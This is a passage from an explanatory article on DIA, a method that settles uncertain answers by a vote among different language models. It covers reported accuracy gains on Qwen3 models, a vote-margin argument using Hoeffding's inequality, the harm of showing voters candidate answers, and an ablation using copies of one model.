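DIA raised average accuracy by 2.45 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 3.05 for Qwen3-4B. It called on the other models for about 17% of questions and used about 2.6 times as many tokens as reasoning alone. Fine-tuning helped on only two of the six tests shown for Qwen3-8B. But with Qwen3-4B, training on correct responses scored higher than DIA on MuSR (66.5% against 64.0%). Neither form of fine-tuning specifically rewarded changing a wrong answer to a right one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well methods such as SCoRe work.

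Part of the reported gain can't come from the vote. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B with DIA answered 17 more of the 198 questions correctly than the baseline did, but the other models voted on only four questions, so the vote can explain at most four of those extra correct answers. The rest must have another source, perhaps differences between separate runs of the same model. Without GPQA-Diamond, the average gains are about 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 for Qwen3-8B, so the overall result holds.

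For Qwen3-8B, DIA's advantage over exchanging answers also comes almost entirely from MuSiQue. But exchanging answers can do harm. On one DetectBench question, two models started with the right answer and abandoned it after reading the others' responses.

### When more votes help

Shen and Yao explain the value of different models with a vote margin:

margin = p − k(1 − p)

Here p is the voters' average chance of being right, and k is the share of wrong votes expected to go to the most popular wrong answer. Suppose p is 40%. If the voters are copies of one model and k is 80%, the margin is 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.60 = −0.08, so adding more copies makes the wrong answer more likely to win. If the voters are different models with the same p but a k of 50%, the margin is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = +0.10, and adding more voters makes the right answer more likely to win.

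To prove this, they compare the right answer with each wrong one in turn. A vote for the right answer counts as +1, a vote for the wrong answer as −1 and any other vote as 0. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that a total of independent votes will fall far below its expected value. For n voters and K possible answers, when the margin is positive:

P(a wrong answer ties or wins) ≤ (K − 1) × e^(−n × margin² / 2)

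This limit is too loose to guarantee anything about a panel of three. With four options and a margin of 0.10, it drops below 100% only at about 220 voters. It also holds only if the voters err independently, but real models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data.

The same reasoning shows why the panel shouldn't see the candidate answers. If each voter copies a wrong candidate with probability c, the margin over that candidate becomes:

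new margin = (1 − c) × old margin − c

If the right answer leads by 0.10 and voters shown a wrong answer copy it 20% of the time, the margin becomes (0.80 × 0.10) − 0.20 = −0.12, which puts the wrong answer ahead. Showing voters a right answer would help them in the same way, so hiding the candidate answers is most useful when no one knows which is right.

To test whether the models need to differ, Shen and Yao replaced the panel with three copies of Qwen3-8B. On the questions that went to a vote, accuracy fell from 53.85% to 19.23% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 54.72% to 24.53% on MuSiQue, but only from 55.81% to 51.16% on MuSR. On the first two tests, the mixed panel also correctly answered every question that the copies got right. This fits the idea that different models make different mistakes, but the mixed panel may have been stronger. Three copies of its best member would have been a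 better comparison. Adding two more models to the panel did not improve results on any of the three tests where the researchers tried it.

A vote also checks only the answer. In the problem about the smallest value, one of the two models that voted for 6 had just calculated 9, yet its vote counted as much as the one backed by sound reasoning. A panel can therefore restore the right answer and leave a false justification in place. By contrast, the evidence audit in medicine, the court's doctrine in law and Lean in mathematics all give a model or a reader something to check the reasoning against.
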